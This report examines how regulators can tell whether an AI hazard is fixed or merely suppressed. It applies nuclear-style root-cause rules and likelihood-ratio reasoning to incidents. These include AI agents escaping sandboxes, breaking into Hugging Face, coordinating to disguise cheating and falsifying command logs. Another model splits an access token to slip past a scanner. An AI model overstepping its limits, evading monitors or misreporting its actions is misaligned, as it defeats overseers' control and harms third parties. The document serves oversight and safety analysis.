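# How Regulators Can Tell a Fixed AI Hazard from a Suppressed One

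## What separates a fixed hazard from a suppressed one

When a company reports that it has dealt with a dangerous fault, a regulator has to find out whether the cause is gone or the fault has only stopped showing. Inspectors of cars, banks and workplaces have worked on this problem for decades. It is harder with AI systems because a developer can often stop a failure from appearing without learning why it appeared, and a suppressed failure can look the same from outside as a fixed one.

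In 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos, which labels the contents of users' pictures, had labelled photos of Alciné and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (The New York Times, 2023) reports that, according to two former employees, Google had trained the system on too few photos of Black people. Fixing the hazard would have meant adding more such photos and making the system able to tell people from apes. Google instead removed the label, so the app labelled nothing as a gorilla.

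WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) describes a test on 40,000 images. Google Photos found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey", and Google confirmed that it was blocking all four terms. Searches for baboons and orangutans still worked, but when The New York Times ran its own test in 2023, lemurs were the only primates the app found.

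The block had therefore spread, and users could not tell whether Google had fixed the underlying error. Google said it had diversified its training images, and Vicente Ordóñez, a computer vision researcher at Rice University, guessed that the app could by then distinguish apes from people. That may well be right, but a search for "gorilla" came back empty either way. The block also did not prevent similar errors in Google's other products. Some years after 2015, the company's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, and Google had to correct that separately before release.

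### Hazards, failures and mitigations

A *hazard* is a condition in a system that can cause harm, and a *failure* is one occasion when the hazard shows. In Google Photos, the hazard was the system's tendency to confuse dark-skinned people with apes, and the label on Alciné's pictures was a failure.

A *mitigation* is any change meant to reduce a hazard, whether or not it addresses the cause. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses the word about as broadly, for measures that make harm less likely or less severe. It takes this usage from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to safety standards. A better set of training photos and a deleted label are both mitigations in this sense, so a regulator needs two narrower terms.

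A hazard is *fixed* when its cause is gone, so the failure does not return when conditions change. It is *suppressed* when the cause remains and something blocks or hides the failure only under some conditions. A regulator can rarely directly observe that a cause is gone, but it can change the conditions and see whether the failure returns.

### Where a mitigation can sit

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers make one. They first pre-train it on billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures and other material. Each time the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts its *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour. This takes weeks or months. In post-training, developers train the model further on selected examples (fine-tuning), or reward good answers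 and penalise bad ones (reinforcement learning). They then build the model into a system. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that adds a chat interface, web access and content processing to a model such as GPT-5. After release, developers keep updating the system, often by more fine-tuning, which doesn't require a new pre-training run.

Developers don't write a model's behaviour into its weights by hand, so they can't find a faulty line and correct it. They can instead change the training data or the weights, add filters, or limit access. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, catalogues the options and their known limits. The weaknesses given below for changes to data and weights come from its catalogue, and those for filters and access limits follow from where these measures are applied.

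| Place | What the developer does | How the failure can come back |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leaves harmful material out | The model infers the missing knowledge from what remains, or a user supplies it |
| Weights | Trains the model to refuse, or to "unlearn" a skill | Fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples can undo the refusals; reworded requests can get round them |
| The product around the model | Adds filters or standing instructions | Someone removes or outwits the filter, and the weights are as they were |
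| Access | Limits who can use the model and what it can reach | The failure remains for everyone inside the limit |

Filters and access limits do not change the weights, so a hazard in the weights remains. Changing the weights may not remove it either. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that current safety training alters surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capabilities in place. Cleaning the training data probably comes closest to addressing the cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research on models whose weights anyone can download, in which removing harmful examples from the training data protected against later harmful fine-tuning ten times better than defences added after training.

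### Three forms of suppression

A suppressed failure may disappear only during tests, only for the inputs the developer patched, or only until someone next changes the system.

A hazard can disappear only during tests, as in cars with a defeat device, software that cleans up the exhaust when it recognises an official emissions test. A language model that can tell an artificial scenario from a real one could behave differently in tests without any such device. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes audits in which an automated auditor gave models opportunities to weaken the controls over them in 16 constructed scenarios. It cautions that a model that takes such an opportunity might not do so in deployment, because the behaviour would have to persist "outside scenarios the model may recognize as artificial". Likewise, a model that behaves well in the audit might not do so in deployment.

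The most direct evidence on patched inputs comes from *Conditional misalignment* (2026). Models fine-tuned to write insecure computer code are known to start misbehaving on unrelated topics too, for example by giving dangerous medical advice. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tried to train this problem away, as a developer might, with up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The resulting models could pass the standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt contained cues related to code.

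A second experiment by Dubiński and colleagues shows the mechanism more clearly. They fine-tuned models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. When poisonous recipes made up 20% of the data, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. It also behaved well when told that the user was bored on a road trip. When told that the user was bored on a fishing trip, it gave a misaligned answer 8.7% of the time, which a test set that never mentioned fish would have missed.

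The obvious check is to test with new questions. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) instructs its automated auditor to invent a new scenario for each failure rather than reuse a known template. This catches a patch fitted to particular wordings, but it would catch the poisoned recipes only if the auditor happened to invent a scenario involving the sea.

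OpenAI's models show how a suppressed problem can return with the next change. They had developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, which OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. The company withdrew the personality in March 2026, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. It also removed the faulty reward and filtered the training data. A regulator that looked only at the March figures would have closed the case too early, because GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and goblins increased again in that model even without the Nerdy personality. For its coding tool Codex, OpenAI added an instruction telling GPT-5.5 to avoid them, and published a command that lets users remove the instruction. The company thus repaired the cause for later training but suppressed the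 symptom in the model it already had.

### What a passed test is worth

A passed test is evidence of a fix only to the extent that a suppressed hazard would have failed it. Two quantities settle how much a pass should count: the share of fixed systems that would pass, written P(pass | fixed), and the share of suppressed systems that would pass as well, P(pass | suppressed). Their quotient is the *likelihood ratio*:

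likelihood ratio = P(pass | fixed) ÷ P(pass | suppressed)

odds of a fix after the pass = odds of a fix before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose a regulator starts with even odds, 1 to 1, that a system is fixed rather than suppressed. The system then passes a test that 99% of fixed systems and 90% of suppressed ones pass. Multiplying the odds by 0.99 ÷ 0.90 = 1.1 gives 1.1 to 1, a probability of 1.1 ÷ 2.1, or about 52%, so the regulator has learned almost nothing. If only 10% of suppressed systems would pass, the ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.10 = 9.9 and the probability rises to 9.9 ÷ 10.9, or about 91%. The developer's announcement ("our system passed") would be the same in both cases.

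The starting odds matter too. If only one reported fix in five removes the cause, passing the weak test raises the probability of a real fix from 20% to about 22%, and passing the strong one raises it to about 71%. Failing is more informative than passing. Starting from even odds, a failure on the weak test cuts the probability of a fix to about 9%.

Repeating a weak test helps less when the results are not independent. Ten independent passes at a ratio of 1.1 would raise the probability of a fix from 50% to about 72%. But a system that passes because the test leaves out the triggering condition will pass all ten times, so the last nine passes add nothing to the first. Google Photos is an extreme case because the blocked label stops the app from calling anyone a gorilla, whether or not its recognition has improved. The ratio is therefore exactly 1, and clean results do not help distinguish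 a fix from suppression, however many there are.

P(pass | suppressed) is the difficult number to estimate because nobody has a set of real products known to be suppressed, but researchers can build one. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to deny them when asked. They then had an AI auditor investigate each model and allowed it ten guesses. The auditor identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used another model to generate varied prompts.

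If a miss counts as a pass, these models passed 64.5% and 42% of the time. The success rates cover only models with something to find, so they don't show how often clean models would pass. On the generous assumption that 99% would, the likelihood ratios are about 1.5 and 2.4, and a pass raises the probability that a model is clean from 50% to 61% or 70%. A regulator would want a considerably higher probability before closing a serious finding.

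The averages also don't carry over from one sort of hidden behaviour to another. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues found that most of the tool's advantage disappeared on models that had learned from demonstrations and received the tougher training.

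*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) considers what an audit can show when nobody has measured its detection rate. If an audit catches each failure with a known probability *p*, dividing the number caught by *p* estimates the true number. For example, catching ten failures at a rate of one in four suggests there were about forty. If *p* is unknown, the audit gives only an upper bound on how well the system behaves. Detection may also weaken as models grow, which is plausible for behaviour selected to evade audits. The audited score can then hold steady while the true score falls.

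### When suppression is good enough

Suppression can still be the right decision. Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, told The New York Times that it was sensible to remove the gorilla label "at least for a while." People seldom need to search for gorillas, and a repeat of the error would have done harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though some attacks get past them. Vehicle regulators similarly accept interim remedies at the start of some recalls.

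Blocking a hazard becomes a problem when the developer presents the block as a repair. A regulator that knows a control is a filter can ask what it stops, who can switch it off, and whether anyone counts what gets through. Kayser-Bril reports in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* that in 2020 a Google service labelled a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer "gun", and the same hand with a light overlay "tool". Google now shows the "gun" label only when the software is highly certain. That threshold could be adequate as a declared control if somebody monitors the errors, but it is not evidence that the software has learned to treat the two hands alike.

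A developer can declare a control before it has finished diagnosing the problem. According to Pearl (2026) in *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'*, OpenAI now aims to publish reports of misbehaviour by its models soon after observing it, even if the company has not fully explained or mitigated it.

Often a hazard has no single cause to remove, and "fixed" is then a matter of degree. Kayser-Bril lists unbalanced training photos, prejudiced human taggers and models that engineers had not optimised for fairness as possible causes of the labelling errors, and notes that only an independent audit could settle which it was. Dubiński and colleagues varied the share of insecure code in a model's fine-tuning data, with harmless conversation making up the rest. When told to format its replies as code, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 43.3% of the time after training on 90% insecure code, and 31.2% after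 training on 20%. Cutting most of the bad data therefore reduced the hazard but left most of it. On the standard questions, misaligned answers stayed at or below about 2% throughout. In such a case a regulator would do better to ask for failure rates under conditions close to the original fault than for a yes or no.

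## Finding the cause and how far it reaches

To test a repair under conditions close to the original fault, a regulator has to know what the fault was. The developer should therefore first provide a *remedy claim* explaining what caused the failure, what it changed, and what should no longer happen. The claim has to be specific enough for someone to prove it wrong. "We have strengthened our safeguards" is too vague because almost any later event would be consistent with it. A developer could instead claim that "agents in this test environment can no longer reach the internet", which a single connection would disprove.

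OpenAI could have made the second claim on July 6, 2026, after rebuilding a server that its AI agents had taken over, but the claim would have been wrong within two days. The company changed its containment several more times by November, and Anthropic had to revise its explanation of similar incidents. Nuclear and medical-device regulators already have rules for judging such explanations, and most of them carry over to AI.

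### What counts as a root cause

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which inspects nuclear power plants, rates safety problems from least to most serious as green, white, yellow or red. A white problem leads to an extra inspection under procedure 95001, *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 2 (Regulatory Response) Inputs* (2026). The plant's operator analyses the cause, and the inspectors must challenge that analysis rather than just confirm that it exists, though they don't have to redo it. The NRC expects the inspection to take 16 to 40 hours for one white problem.

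A root cause has to meet four conditions under the procedure:

- The problem would not have occurred without it.
- The problem will not recur once the operator corrects it.
- Correcting it also prevents similar problems.
- The operator can realistically correct it.

The first two come close to the definition of a fixed hazard, but the third is stricter. Suppose a worker opens the wrong valve because two labels look alike. Relabeling those two valves prevents the same mistake there, but not at other valves with equally confusing labels.

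The fourth condition keeps operators from blaming events outside their control. Nobody can prevent lightning, so lightning is never the root cause, though a failure to prepare for it can be. Similarly, an AI developer can't prevent unknown flaws in another company's software, but it can build its systems so that a single flaw doesn't give access to the internet.

The procedure also lists common mistakes, including one that AI developers could easily make, which is to call something a cause when it only renames the effect. *Reward hacking* means earning a reward in training, or a high score in a test, by a route the designers did not intend, so saying "the model was reward hacking" doesn't explain why it cheated. The developer would have to show which training tasks rewarded cheating, and that a model trained without them cheats less. Analysts may also stop at an intermediate cause, or leave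 out things that should have happened but did not, such as a response to an alarm.

The analysis also covers earlier repairs. If staff leave a valve in the wrong position after the operator has already retrained people because of a similar error, the operator has to explain why the retraining was not enough.

### Where else the fault could be

The operator then has to find out how far the problem reaches, in two senses that NRC (2022) defines for its inspectors. *Extent of condition* is how widely the same fault exists in other equipment at a plant, or in other products, versions or settings of an AI system. *Extent of cause* is how far the root cause could produce other problems, including quite different ones.

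In the NRC's example, staff had misaligned a safety injection system, which supplies emergency cooling water to a reactor. The fire suppression system relied on the same method of tagging and aligning equipment, so the plant changed the fire procedure and trained the fire staff without waiting for a failure in that system.

Suppose an AI model gets out of a test environment through a flaw in one server. Extent of condition covers the other environments that use that server. Extent of cause covers other models that the developer trained the same way, since they may try to get out of other environments in other ways.

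An operator that sets these limits itself may set them too narrowly. For more serious problems, the NRC's procedure 95002, *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 3 (Degraded Performance) Inputs* (2021), has inspectors assess both extents independently. The NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018) describes a case in which inspectors using the lighter procedure accepted a weak extent-of-condition review after an illegal shipment from a nuclear plant. The inspectors' own report described poor procedures for cleaning the spent fuel pool, inaccurate survey records and no formal management of the pool's filters. The panel, which was examining a staff member's dissent, "could not understand the rationale" for accepting the review.

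### Planned repairs and completed ones

The NRC separates completed corrective actions from planned ones. A planned action needs a date and a later inspection, a rule the NRC added in 2020 after an audit of how it followed up on planned actions. The operator must also say how it will measure the success of every action. Inspectors closely examine remedies that consist only of new procedures or more staff training, which the NRC considers "sometimes overused", and may ask about a design change instead.

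Medical-device makers have a similar duty under ISO 13485, the international quality standard that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made part of its own quality rule in February 2026. Clause 8.5.2 requires a manufacturer to find the cause of a defect and act to prevent it from recurring. The manufacturer must also verify that the action hasn't made the device less safe or noncompliant, and review whether the action worked, and a record that engineers installed the change doesn't satisfy either requirement.

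The check for side effects matters for AI because a model can learn from the controls around it. When Anthropic added a detector for escape attempts to its training environments, it modified the detector to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade detection, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### OpenAI's first repair and the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's technical report on the break-in describes a repair that dealt with the known flaws but left the wider problem in place. The company was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents, meaning they used tools and took many steps without a person directing them. Each agent ran in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment without internet access, but could fetch software packages from a shared internal server.

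Agents had misused this server for months. On May 12, 2026, an agent that lacked a file for a training task left a note there asking for it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, which turned the server into a message board. By May 26, agents had reached the internet through the server, and around that time an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden access.

A security alert followed on June 27. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Late on July 4 the server became unavailable, and OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. On July 5 and 6 the company rebuilt the server, removed a shared credential from new workloads and blocked the flaws it knew about. It resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7.

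Agents got back on the internet early on July 8 through a different flaw in the same software. Three attempts to reach outside addresses had failed on July 6, which could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the repair worked. Between July 11 and 13, agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and announced the incident on July 21.

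An extent-of-condition review in early July would have checked the server for other flaws of the same kind. An extent-of-cause review would have had to cover the models too. During the weeks when the old message board and the internet connection were available, OpenAI had trained the agents that set up the new board. By July, some of the hazard was probably in the models' weights, where rebuilding the server could not remove it.

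OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents in. The figures support the first factor. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Other evidence in the same report fits less well with a rare coincidence. In training runs that contributed to the main model, OpenAI found that cheating, probing of the surrounding systems and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication all increased over time. Some of this behaviour had earned rewards. A coincidence may explain why the break-in happened in July, but the trend in training suggests that other models have the same tendency. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code left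 over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator control of the server.

An NRC inspector would also look for causes that no repair addresses. OpenAI disabled ExploitGym, but its plan of action doesn't include checking that the tasks in other tests and training runs can be solved.

### What METR could examine

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had asked for wider investigations than the one it got. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted companies to log such incidents and, for the worst ones, examine the models' "motives" and how training and deployment had produced them.

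OpenAI then invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days on OpenAI's premises, four more than planned. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Because there was so much material, they had to rely on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", for much of the reading.

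About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents found a way to produce the correct answer to any task. They wrongly believed that the scoring software would also check how they obtained it, so they worked together to disguise the cheat. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents made the record show a different command from the one they ran, though only in small trials.

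These findings complicate the explanation in OpenAI's report, which is that the agents wanted to find solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. A developer that accepted OpenAI's explanation might keep answers off any machine an agent could reach. If Wijk and colleagues are right, this would achieve little, because the agents already had the answers and still had a reason to attack.

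The investigation could not determine whether OpenAI's repairs worked. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and OpenAI's planned remedies, according to a shorter summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Nearly all the data came from July 7 to 13, so the investigation also did not cover the activity in May or the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

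Commenters on the LessWrong forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected to these limits. One pointed out that the investigators had no access to the model behind about 95% of the activity. They therefore could not, for example, remove the impossible tasks and see whether that model would still attack. Another argued against calling the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and the investigators' future access depended on the company's goodwill.

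Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the redactions marked in the text, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting decisions. The report is still good evidence of what the agents did that week, but a regulator should not treat it as verification of the remedy.

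### The August changes and the September escape

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had announced the company's main changes on August 18. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It required stronger sandboxes for code written by models, and had designed new network controls so that one compromised program or service would not, by itself, give access to the internet. New monitors examined the models' internal activity, reasoning and actions, using roughly 20% as much computing power as the work they monitored. Staff were to receive an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging a problem. They then had to pause the activity unless they could show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

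On September 20 an internal OpenAI research model found a gap in the network filtering of a restricted training environment and reached the internet (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026). Monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours (Forkast, *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet*, 2026). OpenAI paused training again, and Kahn (2026) writes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had been insufficient.

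In October the company went further, saying that its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). On November 18 OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out controls for research, internal use and release. 日本時事新聞 reports that work now stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and that a halt order stops a research model's output within 35 seconds (2026, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, in Japanese).

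| Change | Cause it addressed | Evidence OpenAI published | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 5–6: server rebuilt | Known flaws and a shared credential | None before tests resumed | Internet access through another flaw on July 8 |
| July 20–25: ExploitGym blocked, main model shut down | The test and the model most involved | Dates of the shutdowns | An escape in September from a training environment, outside this test |
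| August: stronger sandboxes and network controls | One flaw could open a way out | A statement that it had red-teamed the environments | Internet access through a filtering gap on September 20 |
| August: wider monitoring | Staff missed or misjudged early signs | An estimate that the new monitor would have raised the alarm over a day before the break-in | An alert in 15 minutes, then a failed shutdown |
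| August: more alignment training | Training had rewarded cheating and probing | Trends from training runs before the change | A model again used an unintended route to the internet |
| October: offline training | Filters left routes to the internet | Findings from attacks by its own models | Too recent to judge |
| November: automatic stop and 35-second halt | The shutdown failure in September | A stated time limit | Too recent to judge |

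The old hazard is better described as a model's ability to reach the internet from an environment OpenAI believed it had sealed, which means the September incident involved the same hazard. This description matches the NRC's requirement that a correction prevent similar problems, and OpenAI's own August claim was about internet access in general. If the regulator instead described the old hazard as a flawed package server, the September hazard would count as new because the model used a different opening.

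OpenAI could reply that it was still moving its systems to the new controls in August, and that many workloads remained paused until then. But either the September environment already had the full controls and they were not enough, or the company had resumed training there before completing the repair. The August 26 report makes it hard for outsiders to distinguish such cases, because it lists under "Changes made" some tools that OpenAI was still developing, including one to halt tests across the company.

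The August monitoring improved detection. In July, 11 days passed between the renewed internet access and the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. The September alert came well inside the 30-minute target. Regulators should therefore treat detection and shutdown as separate remedy claims, because only the detection claim held up in September.

OpenAI's estimate for the new monitor is weaker evidence than the September alert, because a monitor designed after an incident ought to catch that incident. OpenAI says it has also replayed some other failures with new safeguards in place. According to the technical report, a model's tendency to attack surrounding systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions. That is reassuring for ChatGPT users, but the instructions only suppressed the tendency, and the July break-in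 happened in a research setting that lacked them.

In October work described in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI used its strongest models to attack its own containment. The models found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. Reporting such findings is more informative to a regulator than reporting only that a red-team exercise took place, because the findings show that the test could detect the hazard.

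Taking training offline also comes closer to a fix than filtering did, at least for the hazard of internet access during training. But it does not change a model's tendency to look for unintended routes, which could still matter after release because many models have internet access when customers use them.

### Anthropic's change of explanation

Anthropic began searching its own records after OpenAI's announcement. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, covers 141,006 test runs and describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The models were supposed to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment gave them access.

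In the most serious case by impact, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a company's database containing several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. A third, internal model broke into a company's application and stopped when it recognised that the target was real. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs a model in a test. It argued that the models had believed, perhaps reasonably, that the systems were part of the exercise.

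What counts as a fix depends on which explanation is right. If only the set-up was at fault, Anthropic had to close the connection and confirm before each run that it was closed, and an inspector could check this without studying the model. If the model was also at fault, closing the connection only suppressed the hazard. Anthropic would then have to change the model's behaviour, and the extent of cause would include every other place people use the model.

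A separate incident counted against the narrower explanation. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a similar failure had occurred without the misconfiguration. Correcting the misconfiguration therefore could not satisfy the NRC's third condition.

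By August 31 Anthropic blamed both its operational security and the models. On September 9 it published a fuller assessment, in which it was no longer confident in its earlier account of what Claude had believed, which it had based on the models' written reasoning. It identified two faults: *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and *recklessness*, a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

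Part of the evidence came from re-running Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with altered information. Making it clearer that the environment was real did not meaningfully change the model's actions, although the model acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence that the environment was real was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed other copies of Mythos 5 single results from the incident without the preceding history, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Both experiments test the proposed cause directly, which reading the transcript could not do.

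An extent-of-condition review can look thorough and still miss some of the places where the fault existed. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs but missed a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. The company found it in August among additional runs with internet access, while assembling transcripts for METR. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, reviewed 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other case as serious.

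One can reasonably object to blaming the models. They were instructed to attack, told that the internet was unreachable, and given no limits on where to search. In one test the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use and says that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. That is probably right. Isolation is also far easier to verify than a change in a model's tendencies, so a regulator would have good reason to demand it first.

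The NRC's complaint about renaming the effect also applies to "biased reasoning" and "recklessness", since neither term explains why the model behaved that way. Anthropic looked for an origin in the model's training and found no definitive root cause. Biased reasoning appeared in training transcripts but did not become more common as training went on.

Anthropic made some progress in explaining the recklessness by deliberately introducing a suspected cause. It trained a model on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. Neither the original model nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. The result shows that flawed training tasks can produce such behaviour, but not that they did so in Mythos 5. Anthropic says only that they may have contributed.

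These break-ins required both an open connection and a model that would attack through it, so naming only one as the root cause would leave the other without a remedy. A regulator can ask for a separate remedy claim for each cause, with its own test. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, and to confirm that the task can be solved.

Its evidence on the models is less complete. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the rate on real systems could be lower. A regulator should still leave that part of the finding open, because the cause has not been established and the remaining rate is about 30%.

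## Repeating the failure after the fix

Anthropic obtained its figures of 80% and 30% by running older and newer models through the same simulated version of a test that had gone wrong. In a *replay test* like this one, evaluators run the system again in the situation where it failed, with the mitigation in place. This is the most direct check on a repair, but a system can pass for reasons unrelated to the repair. The failure may have been rare, or the replay may leave out whatever triggered it.

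### Setting up a replay

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a post of July 20, describes a failure that is harder to replay than it looks. OpenAI was testing an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. It gave the model the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one, and submitted its result on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

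To replay this failure, the developer has to preserve the model's weights, both sets of instructions, the tools, and the sandbox with its weakness. The time limit also has to be well over an hour, because a replay that stopped after 30 minutes would pass every time.

Some of this material disappears quickly after an incident. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), rebuilding the package server in July also cleared the agents' message board, so anyone replaying their earlier behaviour would have to restore it from logs. On July 28, OpenAI (2026) reported that it had deactivated and encrypted an internal model involved in the break-in and blocked researchers' access to it. This was a sensible precaution that, unlike deletion, leaves a replay possible, but a regulator would have to arrange for someone to run the model.

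The tester next has to confirm that the old version still fails. If OpenAI has since repaired the weakness in the sandbox, neither version would reach GitHub in a replay, so the result would not show whether the new version is less likely to look for a way out. If the old version no longer fails, the tester has to restore the missing condition inside a sealed copy of the environment before counting any passes. The old version's runs also provide the failure rate that the new version has to improve on.

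Developers often change several things at once. When they do, testing only the versions before and after the fix isn't enough. Running the new model with the old safeguards shows whether training changed its behaviour, and running the old model with the new safeguards shows what the safeguards stop.

The tester then runs the new version many times, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and can act differently in identical situations. During the Hugging Face break-in, some agents that found the message board joined the attack and others declined. One reasoned that the activity was "clearly unethical" and concluded, "We won't." A single replay could have produced either response.

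Even a thousand clean runs of the original case mainly show that the developer has patched that case. In the speedrun example, blocking GitHub would be enough to produce clean runs. The tester therefore also needs *variants*, which keep the essential conflict (the user forbids publication, but a document requests it) and change the rest.

| What to vary | Example | Partial repair it could expose |
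|---|---|---|
| Wording | Rephrase the restriction and use another contest | Training on the original text |
| Tools | Offer email or a file-sharing site instead of GitHub | A block on one website |
| Language | Give the instructions in Portuguese | Training or monitoring that works mainly in English |
| Task length | Let the conflict arise after ten hours | A model that still loses track of early instructions |
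| Surrounding software | Remove the usual standing instructions | A control outside the model |

OpenAI's evidence gives particular reason to vary run length and the surrounding software. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained the new model to do better. If poor memory caused the failures, the old model should have failed more often as runs got longer, and the new model should show a much smaller increase or none. OpenAI reports that the retrained model stayed aligned through longer runs, but gives no lengths or failure rates. ChatGPT's software and instructions made a hundredfold difference to attacks during ExploitGym, so a replay in the wrong setting could miss many failures.

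The situation a replay has to reproduce can include other agents. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because the task did not cover real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one carried on. In a replay without the second agent, the first might have stopped when it hesitated, and the run might have counted as a pass.

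The old version should run on the variants too. If it passes one, the new version's pass on that variant isn't evidence of improvement.

### OpenAI's replay before restoring access

The speedrun was one of several incidents that led OpenAI to pause internal use of the long-running model. In another, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the servers that scored a task. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a string of characters that grants access. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces, which its program reassembled as it ran. The model wrote explicitly that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

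OpenAI built new evaluations from the failures it had observed and trained the model further. It also added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole and can pause it and alert the user. To test the monitor, the company replayed "a small set" of the internal environments where the model had misbehaved. It found that the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and that the ones they missed were all low-severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

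The post contains almost none of the numbers a regulator would need. OpenAI does not give the number of environments or runs, the share of bad actions caught before and after, or the number of false alarms. It also doesn't report how many sessions took place after access resumed, so several weeks without a serious problem could cover a hundred sessions or a hundred thousand.

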